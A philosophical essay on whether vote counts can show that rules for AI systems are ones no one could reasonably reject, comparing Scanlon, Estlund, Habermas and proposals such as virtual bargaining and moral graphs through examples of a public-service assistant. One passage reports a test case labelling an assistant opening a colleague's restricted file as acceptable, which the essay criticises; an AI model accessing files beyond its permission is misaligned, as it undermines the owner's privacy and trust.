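When a principle requires larger sacrifices, it is harder to tell whether people's refusal to accept it shows that it can be reasonably rejected. Scanlon quotes Elizabeth Ashford, who argues that comparing the objections of people in need with those of the people who would help them leads to an extremely demanding duty of aid that no one could reasonably reject. Wealthy voters would probably reject such a duty anyway. Scanlon points out that calling principles "demanding" draws attention to the people who have something to give up,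 when we also need to ask whether those in need have sufficient reason to accept going without help.

But he also acknowledges that his theory seems to require more than many of our considered judgements do. He sees this as a problem, and he allows that such conflicts can be a reason to revise the theory. So if voters reject a demanding duty of aid, the result could be a false failure or a sign that the theory requires too much. We can't tell which from the vote, because it doesn't show whether people considered the reasons on the other side.

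### Who is qualified to object

The political philosopher David Estlund has proposed a way to require general acceptability without giving everyone a veto. He holds that a political justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, so an objection from an unqualified one doesn't block it. He chose "qualified" because it is blander and emptier than "reasonable", so the word itself doesn't settle which points of view count.

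Estlund's requirement concerns the justification of political power, a narrower subject than Scanlon's account of wrongness. It also depends on whether people could accept a justification, not whether they do. That helps with all three kinds of false failure. If the view that some religions deserve less help is unqualified, it can't defeat S2. A group that is holding out may vote against a rule it finds acceptable, and so could someone who is merely reluctant to ask for speech.

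Organisers who wanted to use this idea would have to decide who or what is qualified, and they can't do so by a vote. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters say that only people who accept equal treatment are qualified, and the other 30 say that only people who follow their religion are. Each side recognises only its own members, so each definition wins unanimously if we count only the votes of people who meet it. To choose between these results, we would already have to know whose votes should count.

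The same problem arises in the philosophical theory, because the requirement applies to itself. It must be acceptable to every point of view that it counts as qualified, so the people who hold those views must recognise one another's views, and only those, as qualified. Estlund calls this condition insularity. But more than one group could satisfy it, as the 70 and the 30 do. Estlund (1998) concludes in *The Insularity of the Reasonable* that political liberals must claim that their account of whose acceptance matters is true, and can't rely only on the fact that the people it counts as qualified accept it.

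The philosopher David Copp called a key feature of the requirement a "stipulation". Estlund responds in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) that one way to defend a theory is to establish every step beyond plausible dispute, and another is to set out the claims and argue that the whole approach is better than its rivals. This is a fair answer to a philosophical critic, since few theories could meet the first standard. But it doesn't give organisers a procedure. They would still have to choose a definition of "qualified" and defend it to the people it excludes.

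A hearing majority could abuse that power by deciding that anyone who demands text replies is being unreasonable, and then reporting that all qualified voters had accepted S1. The body also cannot simply leave the decision to experts, because Estlund himself argues that people may have qualified objections to the authority of anyone who claims to be a political expert.

Assessing objections one at a time seems safer than qualifying or disqualifying people. A member of group B who thinks other religions deserve less help may also worry that the assistant will ignore her community's holidays. If the organisers disqualified her, they would lose her good objection along with the bad one. If they assessed each objection separately, they could set aside the bad one and respond to the good one, but they would have to know what her objections were.

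### What better votes could fix

Some of these errors are practical problems that organisers could reduce while still counting votes:

| Cause of the error | What would reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted wishes | Experience of better options, followed by a second vote | Deciding whether someone's yes reflects what she values or what she has given up on |
| Misjudged effects | Trials and realistic examples | Burdens that fall on people by chance after the vote |
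| Absent people | Larger samples and targeted recruitment | People who are not yet born or cannot vote |
| Vague wording | Test cases and revision | Clear rules that some people could reasonably reject |
| Prejudice | Information that corrects false beliefs about others | People who know the facts and still think others deserve less |
| Holding out | Secret votes on a final text | Organised groups that can still block the rule |
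| Small burdens | Votes on rival rules side by side | Voters who ignore the greater burdens on others |

Even if the organisers did all of this, vote counts might not show whether anyone could reasonably reject a statement. Imagine two towns with identical votes on every statement, including S1, on which 96 people agree and four disagree. In the first town, the four are deaf and S1 would shut them out. In the second, every phone and computer automatically turns speech into text, so S1 shuts nobody out, and the four just dislike the assistant's voice. Someone could reasonably reject S1 in the first town, but perhaps no one could in the second.

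Any method that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both towns, because the votes are the same. If it accepts S1, it is wrong about the first town, and if it turns S1 down, it may be wrong about the second. This is true of GAC, max-min agreement and the Community Notes model, and a more sophisticated formula or a larger sample wouldn't change it. Rankings don't help either, since people in both towns could rank the rules in the same order for different reasons.

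The same argument applies to S2. Thirty people might oppose a rule because they look down on others or because they would suffer serious harm under it, and the table would show the same 30 votes either way.

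## What actual acceptance can show

The two towns with identical votes show that no vote count can be right in every case. But a test that is sometimes wrong can still be worth using, and there is a fairly natural argument for using a good one as a proxy for Scanlon's standard.

### The argument for substitution

1. People know how a rule would burden them.
2. They reject rules that would burden them seriously.
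3. They vote sincerely and on good information.
4. The test registers every such rejection.
5. So no one could reasonably reject a rule that passes.

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the argument also assumes that everyone affected has a vote and that a reasonable rejection always rests on a serious burden. The lawn example contradicts the second assumption, because people could reject the racial privilege without losing anything by it. A small burden can also be enough for a reasonable rejection if some alternative would burden everyone even less. "Seriously" therefore has to mean "more heavily than some alternative would burden anyone", and voters can't apply that test unless they know about other people's burdens.

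The first premise is popular with people who want the public to choose the values of AI systems. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider the claim that people know what is good for them better than experts in ethics do. They point out that this could mean people typically know better, or that they do in a particular case. Substitution needs the claim to hold in every case, since one mistaken person may be the only one with an objection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a weaker and much more believable claim that the people most affected by a harm also tend to know more about it.

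That is a good reason to ask deaf residents about S1, the voice-only rule, but it gives the other votes no extra value. The 96 hearing voters may know their own burdens perfectly, and their agreement shows that S1 suits hearing people. If another 900 hearing people voted, the percentage would be more precise, but the public body would learn nothing more about the deaf residents.

Steingrüber and Baum challenge the second premise by citing Brexit, Trump and the climate crisis as cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests. Perhaps those voters cared about something else, but that is also a problem for the premise, because it means they weren't using their votes to report burdens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate preferences about one's own welfare from judgements about what is best overall. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted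 short stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should be allowed to write them. People voting on Polis are asked only whether they agree, so each voter decides whether to answer about their own welfare or about what is best overall. If the organisers asked voters directly how a rule would affect their own lives, a complaint would be a good reason to investigate.

The third premise fails when voters misjudge a rule or hold out for a concession, which trials and secret ballots can only partly prevent.

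The fourth premise is false for most of the tests described so far, because they can pass a rule that a small group rejects. A unanimity requirement would register every rejection, even prejudiced rejections of S2, the rule that users of every religion get equal help.

Actual acceptance can still be evidence of how a rule affects particular people. If those with the most to lose from the rule have tried it, understand it, could safely refuse it and could not be outvoted, and they still accept it, then it probably doesn't burden them much more than the alternatives would. A high score in two opinion groups is much weaker evidence of this.

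### How much a pass should change our minds

Acceptance may still be evidence when the premises are only partly true. *Contractualism*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes agreement in modern contract theories as revealing reasons rather than creating obligations. How much acceptance reveals depends on how often people accept good rules and how often they accept bad ones.

Call a rule sound if no one could reasonably reject it, and rejectable if someone could. Imagine 1,400 proposed rules, half of them sound, in a vote that sound rules pass 80% of the time and rejectable ones 30% of the time. (All the numbers in this calculation are invented.)

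| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rules | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Rejectable rules | 210 | 490 | 700 |

Before the vote, the probability that any given rule is sound is 50%. If it passes, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}=\frac{560}{770}\approx 73\%$$

If a rule fails the vote, the probability that it is not reasonably rejectable falls to 140/630, or about 22%. Either result is therefore evidence about whether a rule is rejectable, although more than a quarter of the rules that pass are rejectable.

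Now suppose that rejectable rules also pass 80% of the time, because the people they burden are too few to affect the score. Then 560 sound and 560 rejectable rules pass, so a rule that passes has a 50% probability of being sound, the same as before the test. However large the majority, a pass is evidence that a rule is sound only if rejectable rules pass less often than sound ones.

Actual acceptance can even count against a rule. When a rule gives most people some convenience at the expense of a few, it may be more popular than the sound alternative, as S1 was more popular than S4, the rule of text with voice on request. If sound rules pass 60% of the time in such cases and rejectable ones pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that a rule is sound from 50% to about 43%.

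Most lists of proposals will contain both easy and hard cases. Suppose that 500 of the 700 rejectable rules burden many people, and only 50 of these pass. The other 200 burden a few people, and 160 of these pass. The total is still 210, so the probability after a pass is still 73%. But the share of rejectable rules that burden only a few people rises from 29% before the vote to 76% among those that pass, because the vote removes most of the bad rules that many people could notice for themselves. Checks for mistakes should therefore begin with rules that burden small groups.

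Repeating the vote with a new sample raises the probability that a passing rule in the mixed list is sound to only 77%, compared with about 88% if the two results were independent. The 200 rejectable rules that burden few people have the same 80% chance of passing every vote as the 700 sound rules, so no number of further votes could raise the probability above 78%.

The same difficulty affects Condorcet's jury theorem, a famous mathematical argument for majority voting. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters make their mistakes independently. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But hearing voters who never think about deafness are all likely to make the same mistake about S1.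 Steingrüber and Baum write that real cases almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Versions with weaker assumptions exist, but their supporters would have to show that those assumptions hold for the vote in question. Experts could also use the theorem to defend a vote among themselves.

Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem requires that there be a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about morality that leads many people to favour a vote. This is less of a problem for a contractualist, because Scanlon thinks there are facts about reasons.

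Nobody can calculate the two pass rates from the votes alone, because that requires knowing which rules are sound. Organisers could estimate them by adding rules with known faults to the list, such as S1 and a few others that each exclude a different small group. If most of these passed, the organisers would know not to rely on a pass. They would still need some way other than the vote to judge the planted rules.

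### Habermas and the demand for a real discussion

So far, acceptance has mattered only as a sign of something else, but Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind's researchers named their mediation system, gives it a larger role. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) sets out the discourse principle, (D), which holds that a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people try to convince one another with reasons. A second principle, (U), applies this to morality. It requires that everyone could jointly and freely accept the effects that general compliance with the norm would foreseeably have on each person's interests and values.

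This is close to Scanlon's test in some ways. Both concern the general effects of a rule on each person. An early version of (U), given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, even requires people to prefer these effects to those of the known alternatives.

Acceptance here doesn't mean a bargain that each side makes for its own advantage. People accept the norm because the reasons have convinced them that it deserves recognition. Habermas lists four conditions for such a discussion:

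- It is open to anyone who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- Participants mean what they say.
- Nothing but the better reasons moves them to say yes or no.

Habermas thinks that agreement about a fact under these conditions is only evidence of the truth, while agreement on a moral norm also helps make the norm valid. Scanlon doesn't think this account goes deeper than his own. He suspects that it, too, ultimately rests on claims about which reasons people have.

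Habermas also requires an actual discussion. Immanuel Kant believed that each of us could test a norm alone, by imagining ourselves in everyone else's place. Habermas replies that this works only if people's lives and interests are fairly alike, and that nobody can accept or reject a norm on another person's behalf. An official who can hear might imagine being deaf and conclude that S1 is acceptable because residents can call through a relay operator. A deaf resident could tell him that the relay closes at five and that she doesn't want an operator to hear about her debts.

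A discussion with everyone affected is impossible, so Habermas allows participants to argue on behalf of people who are absent, including the unborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in the extreme case, two people could then speak for all of humanity, and their conversation would be hard to distinguish from one person's thought experiment.

It also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. "Joint" acceptance may mean only that people's separate judgements coincide, or it may mean a single collective judgement. If it is a collective judgement, no participant has a reason to judge from her own perspective before the others have decided. A norm would also stop being valid as soon as somebody departed from it, so we could never criticise that person for doing so.

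These are good objections to the idea that agreement creates validity, but they are much weaker as objections to the demand for conversation, because the official in the example learns something from the resident that he would not have thought of on his own.

The voting systems fall far short of meeting the four conditions. Polis participants can submit statements but can't reply to one another, and Habermas Machine users never talk to each other. The peacebuilders came closer when a small group discussed what their rule about the October 7th attack should forbid. But the percentages from the final vote can't show that better reasons produced the agreement. Using (D) to defend a published score would require a record of the discussion that led to it.

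### Who may choose the values of an AI system

One can care about actual acceptance without following Habermas. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that even if a company found the true moral theory, it would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different values. If it built the theory into a powerful technology anyway, it would impose its values on others, which could become a form of domination.

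Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. These could be principles that people already support for different reasons, would choose without knowing their own position in society, or adopt through discussion and voting. Unlike a sound argument, a vote can show that people have actively endorsed the principles, and this endorsement makes the principles binding in a way they would not otherwise be. He thinks such endorsement may be unnecessary for less powerful systems but important for those that make decisions on a national or international scale.

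*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also recommends principles that people reach through fair social deliberation and actively endorse. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that it is not enough for a model to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these aims have the wrong kind of justification and give too little guidance when several parties are involved. In their view, principles produced by a fair process meet the standard of public justification.

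Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this case rests on the wrongness of coercion. If nobody can prove which values are right, the people who set an AI system's rules may be coercing its users, and a democratic decision might make that coercion legitimate. Each of the argument's four steps is open to dispute.

*A system's rules can coerce users who cannot easily go elsewhere.* An assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce people who can buy it from a butcher. The public body's assistant can coerce residents, because they have no other public body to deal with.

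People who say the coercion would be unjustified without a vote have to be confident that coercion is normally wrong, while claiming to be uncertain about morality in general. They can hold both views, since people may be surer of some moral claims than of others, but they should explain why they are surer of this one. Rules for deciding under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each theory by its probability, might justify a choice without a vote.

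A democratic process can lend authority to S1 only if its voting rule survives the same comparison of objections that S1 failed. Every process has rules about who votes and how many votes are enough, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules. A deaf resident, for example, has an obvious objection to a procedure that lets a large majority decide whether she can use a public service. The body could instead guarantee a text channel and let residents vote on the rest, which would take almost nothing from the others.

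Experts might avoid the coercion by making sure that people always have a choice between differently designed systems. If the body kept a good text service with human staff, a voice-only assistant would no longer force anything on deaf residents, whoever had designed it.

Agreement may also be too vague to regulate anything. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, which found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed substantially on what these principles mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share. Steingrüber and Baum worry that if somebody adds the missing detail, the threat of illegitimate coercion returns. They favour a mix of expert judgement, public participation where it is most useful, and safeguards against a single dominant AI system.

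A fair process might not give everyone the same weight. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on Gabriel's approach, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On S1, the four deaf voters have much stronger claims than anyone else. Giving everyone an equal vote could therefore treat the voters' claims unfairly on Broome's view.

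### Persuaded, or justified

Democratic and discursive views both give weight to what people come to accept, which is a problem if people accept things for bad reasons. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans read sayings unrelated to the political divide. They agreed more with a saying when it was attributed to a politician in their own party and less when it was attributed to one in the other party, even though any reasons for believing it were the same.

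The same could happen with S4. If group A's favourite politician announced that she had written it, agreement would probably rise in A and fall in B, and its scores would change even though nobody's burdens had.

Loi concludes that when people can't check a claim for themselves, it is sensible to consider who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it. A conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax is different evidence from the same argument in an environmental group's leaflet. Hearing voters who support S4 because an organisation of deaf people recommends it have a fairly good reason, but their votes look the same as those of people who just followed their party.

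Language models are not a neutral substitute for asking people, because their rating of an argument can depend on who is said to have made it. Loi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. The same change of source made almost no difference for a civil-rights argument. If a public body used such a model to predict how residents would rate a rule, the prediction might depend on whose name was on the proposal.

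On a contractualist view, what persuades someone can therefore differ from what is justified to her. Persuading the voters who think that other religions deserve less help to drop that view would increase agreement with S2 and bring their views closer to what they have reason to think. Persuading deaf residents to stop wanting to handle their own affairs would also increase agreement, in this case with S1, but it would move their views further from what they have reason to think.

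Critics can reply that if justification doesn't depend on convincing a resident, an official who wants to overrule her can always claim that she has been given a good enough reason. That danger is real, and it is the best argument for Habermas's demand that she be there to answer. But she would answer with reasons, and good reasons count even when they persuade nobody.

### Soundness, legitimacy and stability

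Passing such a test might support three different claims about a rule. The rule might be sound, meaning no one could reasonably reject it. It might be legitimate, meaning somebody has the right to impose it on people who disagree. Or it might be stable, meaning people will go on supporting it. Gabriel wants people to affirm the chosen principles even after seeing them in practice.

A rule can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose residents vote for S1, and an engineer who knows better secretly programs the assistant to follow S4. Her rule is sound, as far as anyone has shown, but she had no authority to choose it. Following the vote would have given the body a better claim to authority but a worse rule. S1 might also be very stable, because the 96 people who like it would have no reason to change their minds and the other four could do little to change it.

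Votes are probably most useful on questions of legitimacy. A resident who loses a fair vote about the assistant's tone of voice or opening greeting has been treated as an equal, and she can reasonably be expected to put up with the result. But a vote can't authorise everything. Gabriel says that some practices are so oppressive or harmful that designers may have to build in constraints against them, however widely a society supports them. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards for AI systems to be justified to each person on grounds no one can reasonably reject and, where the systems exercise power over people, to be legitimate as well.

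A single vote is weak evidence of stability, particularly if nobody has lived under the rule yet. The body could repeat the vote after a year. A fall in support among people who use the assistant every day would be more informative than the original 96%. Continued support would be encouraging, although people can get used to a bad arrangement.

Actual acceptance affects right and wrong in one way even in Scanlon's theory. Sometimes people need a shared practice and several different ones would do, as with the conventions that protect privacy. Under Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices, it is then wrong to violate the one they have widely accepted, provided it is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome.

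Suppose the assistant could delete conversations after 30 days or after 60, and no one could reasonably reject either rule. Before residents settle on one, an official who keeps a conversation for 45 days may do nothing wrong. Once residents have widely accepted the 30-day rule and rely on it, their acceptance makes it wrong for her to keep the conversation that long. Acceptance could not make S1 binding in the same way, because a practice that needlessly shuts people out doesn't meet the principle's conditions, however many people have accepted it.

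## Tests that compare objections instead of counting votes

The two towns with identical votes differ only in why four people oppose S1, the voice-only rule, so a test can tell the towns apart only if it uses those reasons. Researchers have proposed that AI systems take reasons into account by simulating a negotiation between the people affected, comparing the weight of their objections, or learning which values people consider wiser in a given situation.

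### Simulating an agreement

Everyone affected by a decision could in principle meet and negotiate, but that is usually too slow and expensive. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system approximate the agreement people would reach, and put in more effort when more is at stake. The system can save effort by not bringing people together, by settling many cases at once, or both:

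| | People negotiate | The system simulates them | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly on a single question | Virtual bargaining | Precedents |
| Weights for each person's welfare | A health body that negotiates how to share out resources | Estimating how much a decision would seem to value someone's welfare | Stored weights |
| General rules | A legislature | Universalisation: imagining that everyone acts on the rule | Stored rules |

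Misyak and Chater described virtual bargaining in 2014 as a cognitive science theory of social decision-making. According to the theory, people who can't talk something over work out what they would agree on if they could. In the version that Levine and colleagues tested, a language model lists everyone involved and the possible actions, including ones nobody has mentioned. It then predicts what these people would agree to if they were all present, knew all the facts and had unlimited time.

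To choose a method, the system compares benefits with costs. If method $m$ leads to arrangement $x_m$, it should pick the method that maximises

$$E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Big]$$

where $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ is what person $i$ gains compared with no cooperation, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Suppose that following a stored rule costs 1 and simulating a bargain costs 3. If the simulation would raise the expected product from 10 to 14, it is worth the effort, since 14 − 3 = 11 and 10 − 1 = 9. If it would only raise the product from 2 to 3, the system should follow the rule.

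Levine and colleagues tried a simpler version on four language models. They told the models to apply an obvious rule if a case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a bargain if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. In one story, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The researchers considered this acceptable because everyone could benefit. In another, Hank would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the neighbour's drains, which they considered unacceptable.

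The main test used 240 similar cases about AI agents. Models that always followed rules did well when the rule fitted the case, but poorly when breaking it would have benefited everyone. Models that always simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on both kinds of case, but produced the most text. Models allowed to choose between the two methods were highly accurate and produced less text. Having this choice helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

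The researchers labelled an answer correct if it led to mutual benefit, and the bargaining prompt told the models to treat mutual benefit as the moral answer and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The scores therefore show that models can follow this method, but not that its answers are right.

The bargaining prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would not set a precedent. In one case, an AI assistant can open a colleague's restricted file while he is unreachable, and doing so could win his collaborator's group a $1 million grant. Under the case's label, the assistant may open the file. But Scanlon asks about principles for general use, and if assistants were allowed to open restricted files whenever they expected the owner to agree, nobody could rely on a file being private. Universalisation would come closer to Scanlon's question because it tests a rule by what would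 happen if everyone acted on it.

Mutual benefit is also a different aim from finding rules that no one could reasonably reject, which Levine and colleagues mention in a footnote as another possible objective. The difference affects S1. Suppose that, compared with having no assistant, each of the 96 hearing voters gains 6 from S1 and 5 from S4 (text, with voice on request), while each of the four deaf voters gains nothing from S1 and 5 from S4. The product for S1 is zero, so S4 wins. But if each deaf voter gains just 0.1 from S1, perhaps because a relative can now call the service at night, the product for S1 divided by the product for S4 is

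$$\left(\frac{6}{5}\right)^{96}\times\left(\frac{0.1}{5}\right)^{4}\approx 6.4$$

and S1 wins. Ninety-six small conveniences now outweigh four people's near-exclusion, which is the kind of adding up that Scanlon's 1998 view rules out. The product can't register how much is at stake for the deaf voters either. If all of their gains were ten times as large, both products would grow by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

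Choosing the method by the stakes is also difficult because the stakes may not be clear in advance. If the designers think of voice output as a routine interface decision, the system will apply a simple rule, such as using the format most people like. The system would already need input from a deaf resident to identify the case as one that deserved more effort.

### Weighing objections against one another

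*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) stays closer to Scanlon by representing each person's reasons separately. For every person and every value, such as privacy or wellbeing, the system stores a weight for how strongly the person thinks a fact bears on that value. It also stores a minimum weight and drops any reason that falls below it.

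The system then builds an argument for or against the action from each remaining reason. Logical rules ensure that people argue only on their own behalf. For example, if an action would injure one person, another can't object because of that injury alone. When two arguments conflict, the one with the greater weight wins, regardless of how many arguments are on each side.

Their worked case is about a home assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's partner is talking to the assistant, which has to decide whether to tell. The limit is 2 for everyone, and the weights are:

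| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy weight is below the limit, so it is ignored. The smoker's autonomy weight reaches the limit but supports no argument, because the relevant rule covers only the person who would receive the information. The smoker's privacy, with a weight of 3, is then compared with the partner's interest in making informed choices, with a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to the disclosure, another rule would have cancelled the privacy argument, and the assistant would have told the partner.

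Marcos-Vidal and colleagues considered accepting only arguments that succeed from everyone's point of view, but found this too cautious. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched, the owner's weak objection to the scratch could prevent the system from reaching a verdict. Comparing weights avoids this. For example, if being able to use the service has a weight of 5 for a deaf resident and convenience has a weight of 2 for each hearing resident, S1 fails no matter how many hearing residents there are.

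The result depends on the weights. If the partner's autonomy had a weight of 4, the assistant would reveal the secret, but if it had a weight of 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and leave no verdict. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to typically set the weights or infer them from context. They acknowledge that people who set their own weights could exaggerate them to win, and that the connection between a greater weight and a reasonable rejection is still informal.

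Using people's own values also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. The deaf woman who has stopped wanting to handle her own affairs might give autonomy a weight of 1, and the system would discard her best objection. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues intend this, because they hold that people can't reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values, but on Scanlon's view she still has that objection.

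The framework also evaluates one action at a time, so it can't by itself identify a better option. A smoker and their partner might both prefer that the assistant encourage the smoker to bring up the subject, but the framework is applied only to whether the assistant should tell the partner.

### Asking which value is wiser

People's values may also change once they understand a situation better. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise both popularity votes and bridging for ignoring this kind of learning. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, has four steps:

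1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI model should respond in a difficult situation. If someone answers with a slogan, it asks what she has paid attention to in similar choices of her own.
2. The chatbot turns her answers into a values card, a short list of what she attends to because it matters in itself and not just as a means to something else.
3. A language model writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns.
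4. If a majority agree, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. It then ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm known from web search, which gives a value more credit if highly ranked values point to it.

The last step allows indirect support. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the first judgement also supports D, even though nobody compared D with B.

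Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions, including how to advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value ended up in a fair position. Comparable samples who used Polis gave lower ratings on every legitimacy question the researchers considered relevant.

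These ratings also measure acceptance, so they don't show that the winning values answer anyone's strongest objection. A more relevant result concerns "Informed Autonomy", the value expressed most often in 60 conversations with people who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more participants' judgements came in, it rose towards the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is only one value on one question, but it suggests that people can recognise an insight from someone whose experience they don't share.

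Something similar could happen with S1. A hearing resident might first value quick, natural conversation, then read a story about an official who meets a deaf resident and starts to ask whether each person can use the answer. If most participants thought the official had become wiser, the deaf voters' concern could win without a deaf majority. But a majority still has to agree, and the story may influence their judgment. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues warn that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases. They also expect some conflicts to be purely about power, with no wiser value that both sides could accept. For these, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

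Little follow-up evidence has appeared. A funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, set out plans for an open dataset, a trained model and an academic paper within about four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a model that marks which values inspired parts of its answers, but trained it on synthetic conversations rather than a public's judgements and published no paper with it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still argues for structured descriptions of values, partly because a slogan doesn't reveal what the person behind it cares about. But it describes such approaches as "still mostly theoretical" and leaves open whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations.

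### An objection procedure for S1 and S2

None of these proposals covers everything that a practical test would need, but they can be combined with Scanlon's comparison. A public body could use the following procedure:

1. *List the affected positions.* These include positions that no voter occupies.
2. *Collect the strongest objection from each position.* An objection must explain how the rule would burden or demean the person in that position. Tastes and opinions about what other people deserve don't count.
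3. *Name an alternative.* The objector, with help if she needs it, has to propose a rule that would avoid the problem.
4. *Compare the objections in pairs.* The body collects objections to the alternative in the same way. If the original objection is stronger than every one of these, the original rule fails.

For S1 and S2 (equal help for users of every religion), the comparisons might look like this:

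| Rule | Objection | Alternative | Strongest objection to the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "I am deaf and couldn't use the service." | S4: text, with voice on request | "I am blind and would have to ask for speech every time." | S1 fails |
| S2 | "People of other religions deserve less help." | Help our religion first | No comparison needed | The objection doesn't count |
| S2 | "My community would wait longer if everyone got equal help." | Help our religion first | "We would wait even longer, and only because of our religion." | S2 stands |
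| S2 | "Identical help would ignore our holidays." | Equal help that allows for religious needs | "Staff would have to learn about more holidays." | S2 stands, with clearer wording |

Although 96% of each group agreed with S1, four people's objection is enough to defeat it. S2 survives even though 30 of the 50 voters in group B did not agree with it, because none of their objections justifies giving other people less help. Adding 3,000 voters with the same objections wouldn't change either result. S2 might fail if the 30 could show that it would seriously harm them in some other way.

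The procedure can also distinguish the two towns. In the second town, the four opponents would say they dislike the assistant's voice, which is a matter of taste, so S1 would stand unless someone else had a better objection.

The first step may reveal the resident who can neither read nor manage to ask for speech. S4 would exclude her as S1 excludes deaf residents, so S1 no longer loses to S4 in a one-to-one comparison. The third step then matters because somebody might propose giving every answer in both speech and text. The worst burden under this rule may be having to mute the assistant in public. If so, both S1 and S4 fail, and the body has found a better rule than any on the original list.

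### Who judges how strong an objection is

In these examples, being excluded is clearly worse than having to ask for speech. Other cases will be closer. For instance, a text channel might cost so much that a branch office elderly residents depend on would have to close, and someone would have to decide whose objection is stronger. If Scanlon's 2025 view is correct, they would also have to decide when many smaller burdens balance a larger one. Replacing vote counts means someone has to make these judgments, and there are three obvious candidates.

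Officials know how the service works and what each alternative would cost, and residents can hold them responsible for a bad decision. But they would be judging objections to their own plans. If S1 is the cheapest option, they have an incentive to describe a modest expense as a heavy burden on taxpayers. They could still supply the facts while someone else compares the objections.

A randomly chosen panel of residents has less reason to defend the body's plans. But if 4% of residents are deaf, a panel of 12 has about a 61% chance of having no deaf member, so the body should invite people from every affected position to speak to the panel. Panel members might still disagree and have to vote, but they would vote on which of two objections is stronger, after listening to both, and not on which rule they like. Members who can hear could all underestimate how bad exclusion is, so the panel should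 explain its decision in writing and let deaf residents respond.

Panels also take time. Levine and colleagues think actual negotiation matters most in new situations that involve many parties. A new public service fits that description better than thousands of everyday requests to an assistant.

A language model could compare thousands of objections at little expense, and there is some evidence that models can recognise which values are at stake. For *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 graduate students checked the values that a model had assigned to the choices in 120 moral dilemmas. They agreed with the labels 80.3% of the time for one set of values and 83.5% for another. But they only had to accept or reject the model's labels, which is easier than finding the right ones themselves. Recognising that S1 involves access and convenience also doesn't settle which matters more.

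Models may not be neutral when they make that comparison. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) reports that they favour particular moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. A judge that favours Bentham's theory might add up the convenience of 96 hearing residents and let S1 pass. Loi reported that GPT-6 Sol is sensitive to the source of an argument, which suggests that a model might also underrate an objection from an unpopular group.

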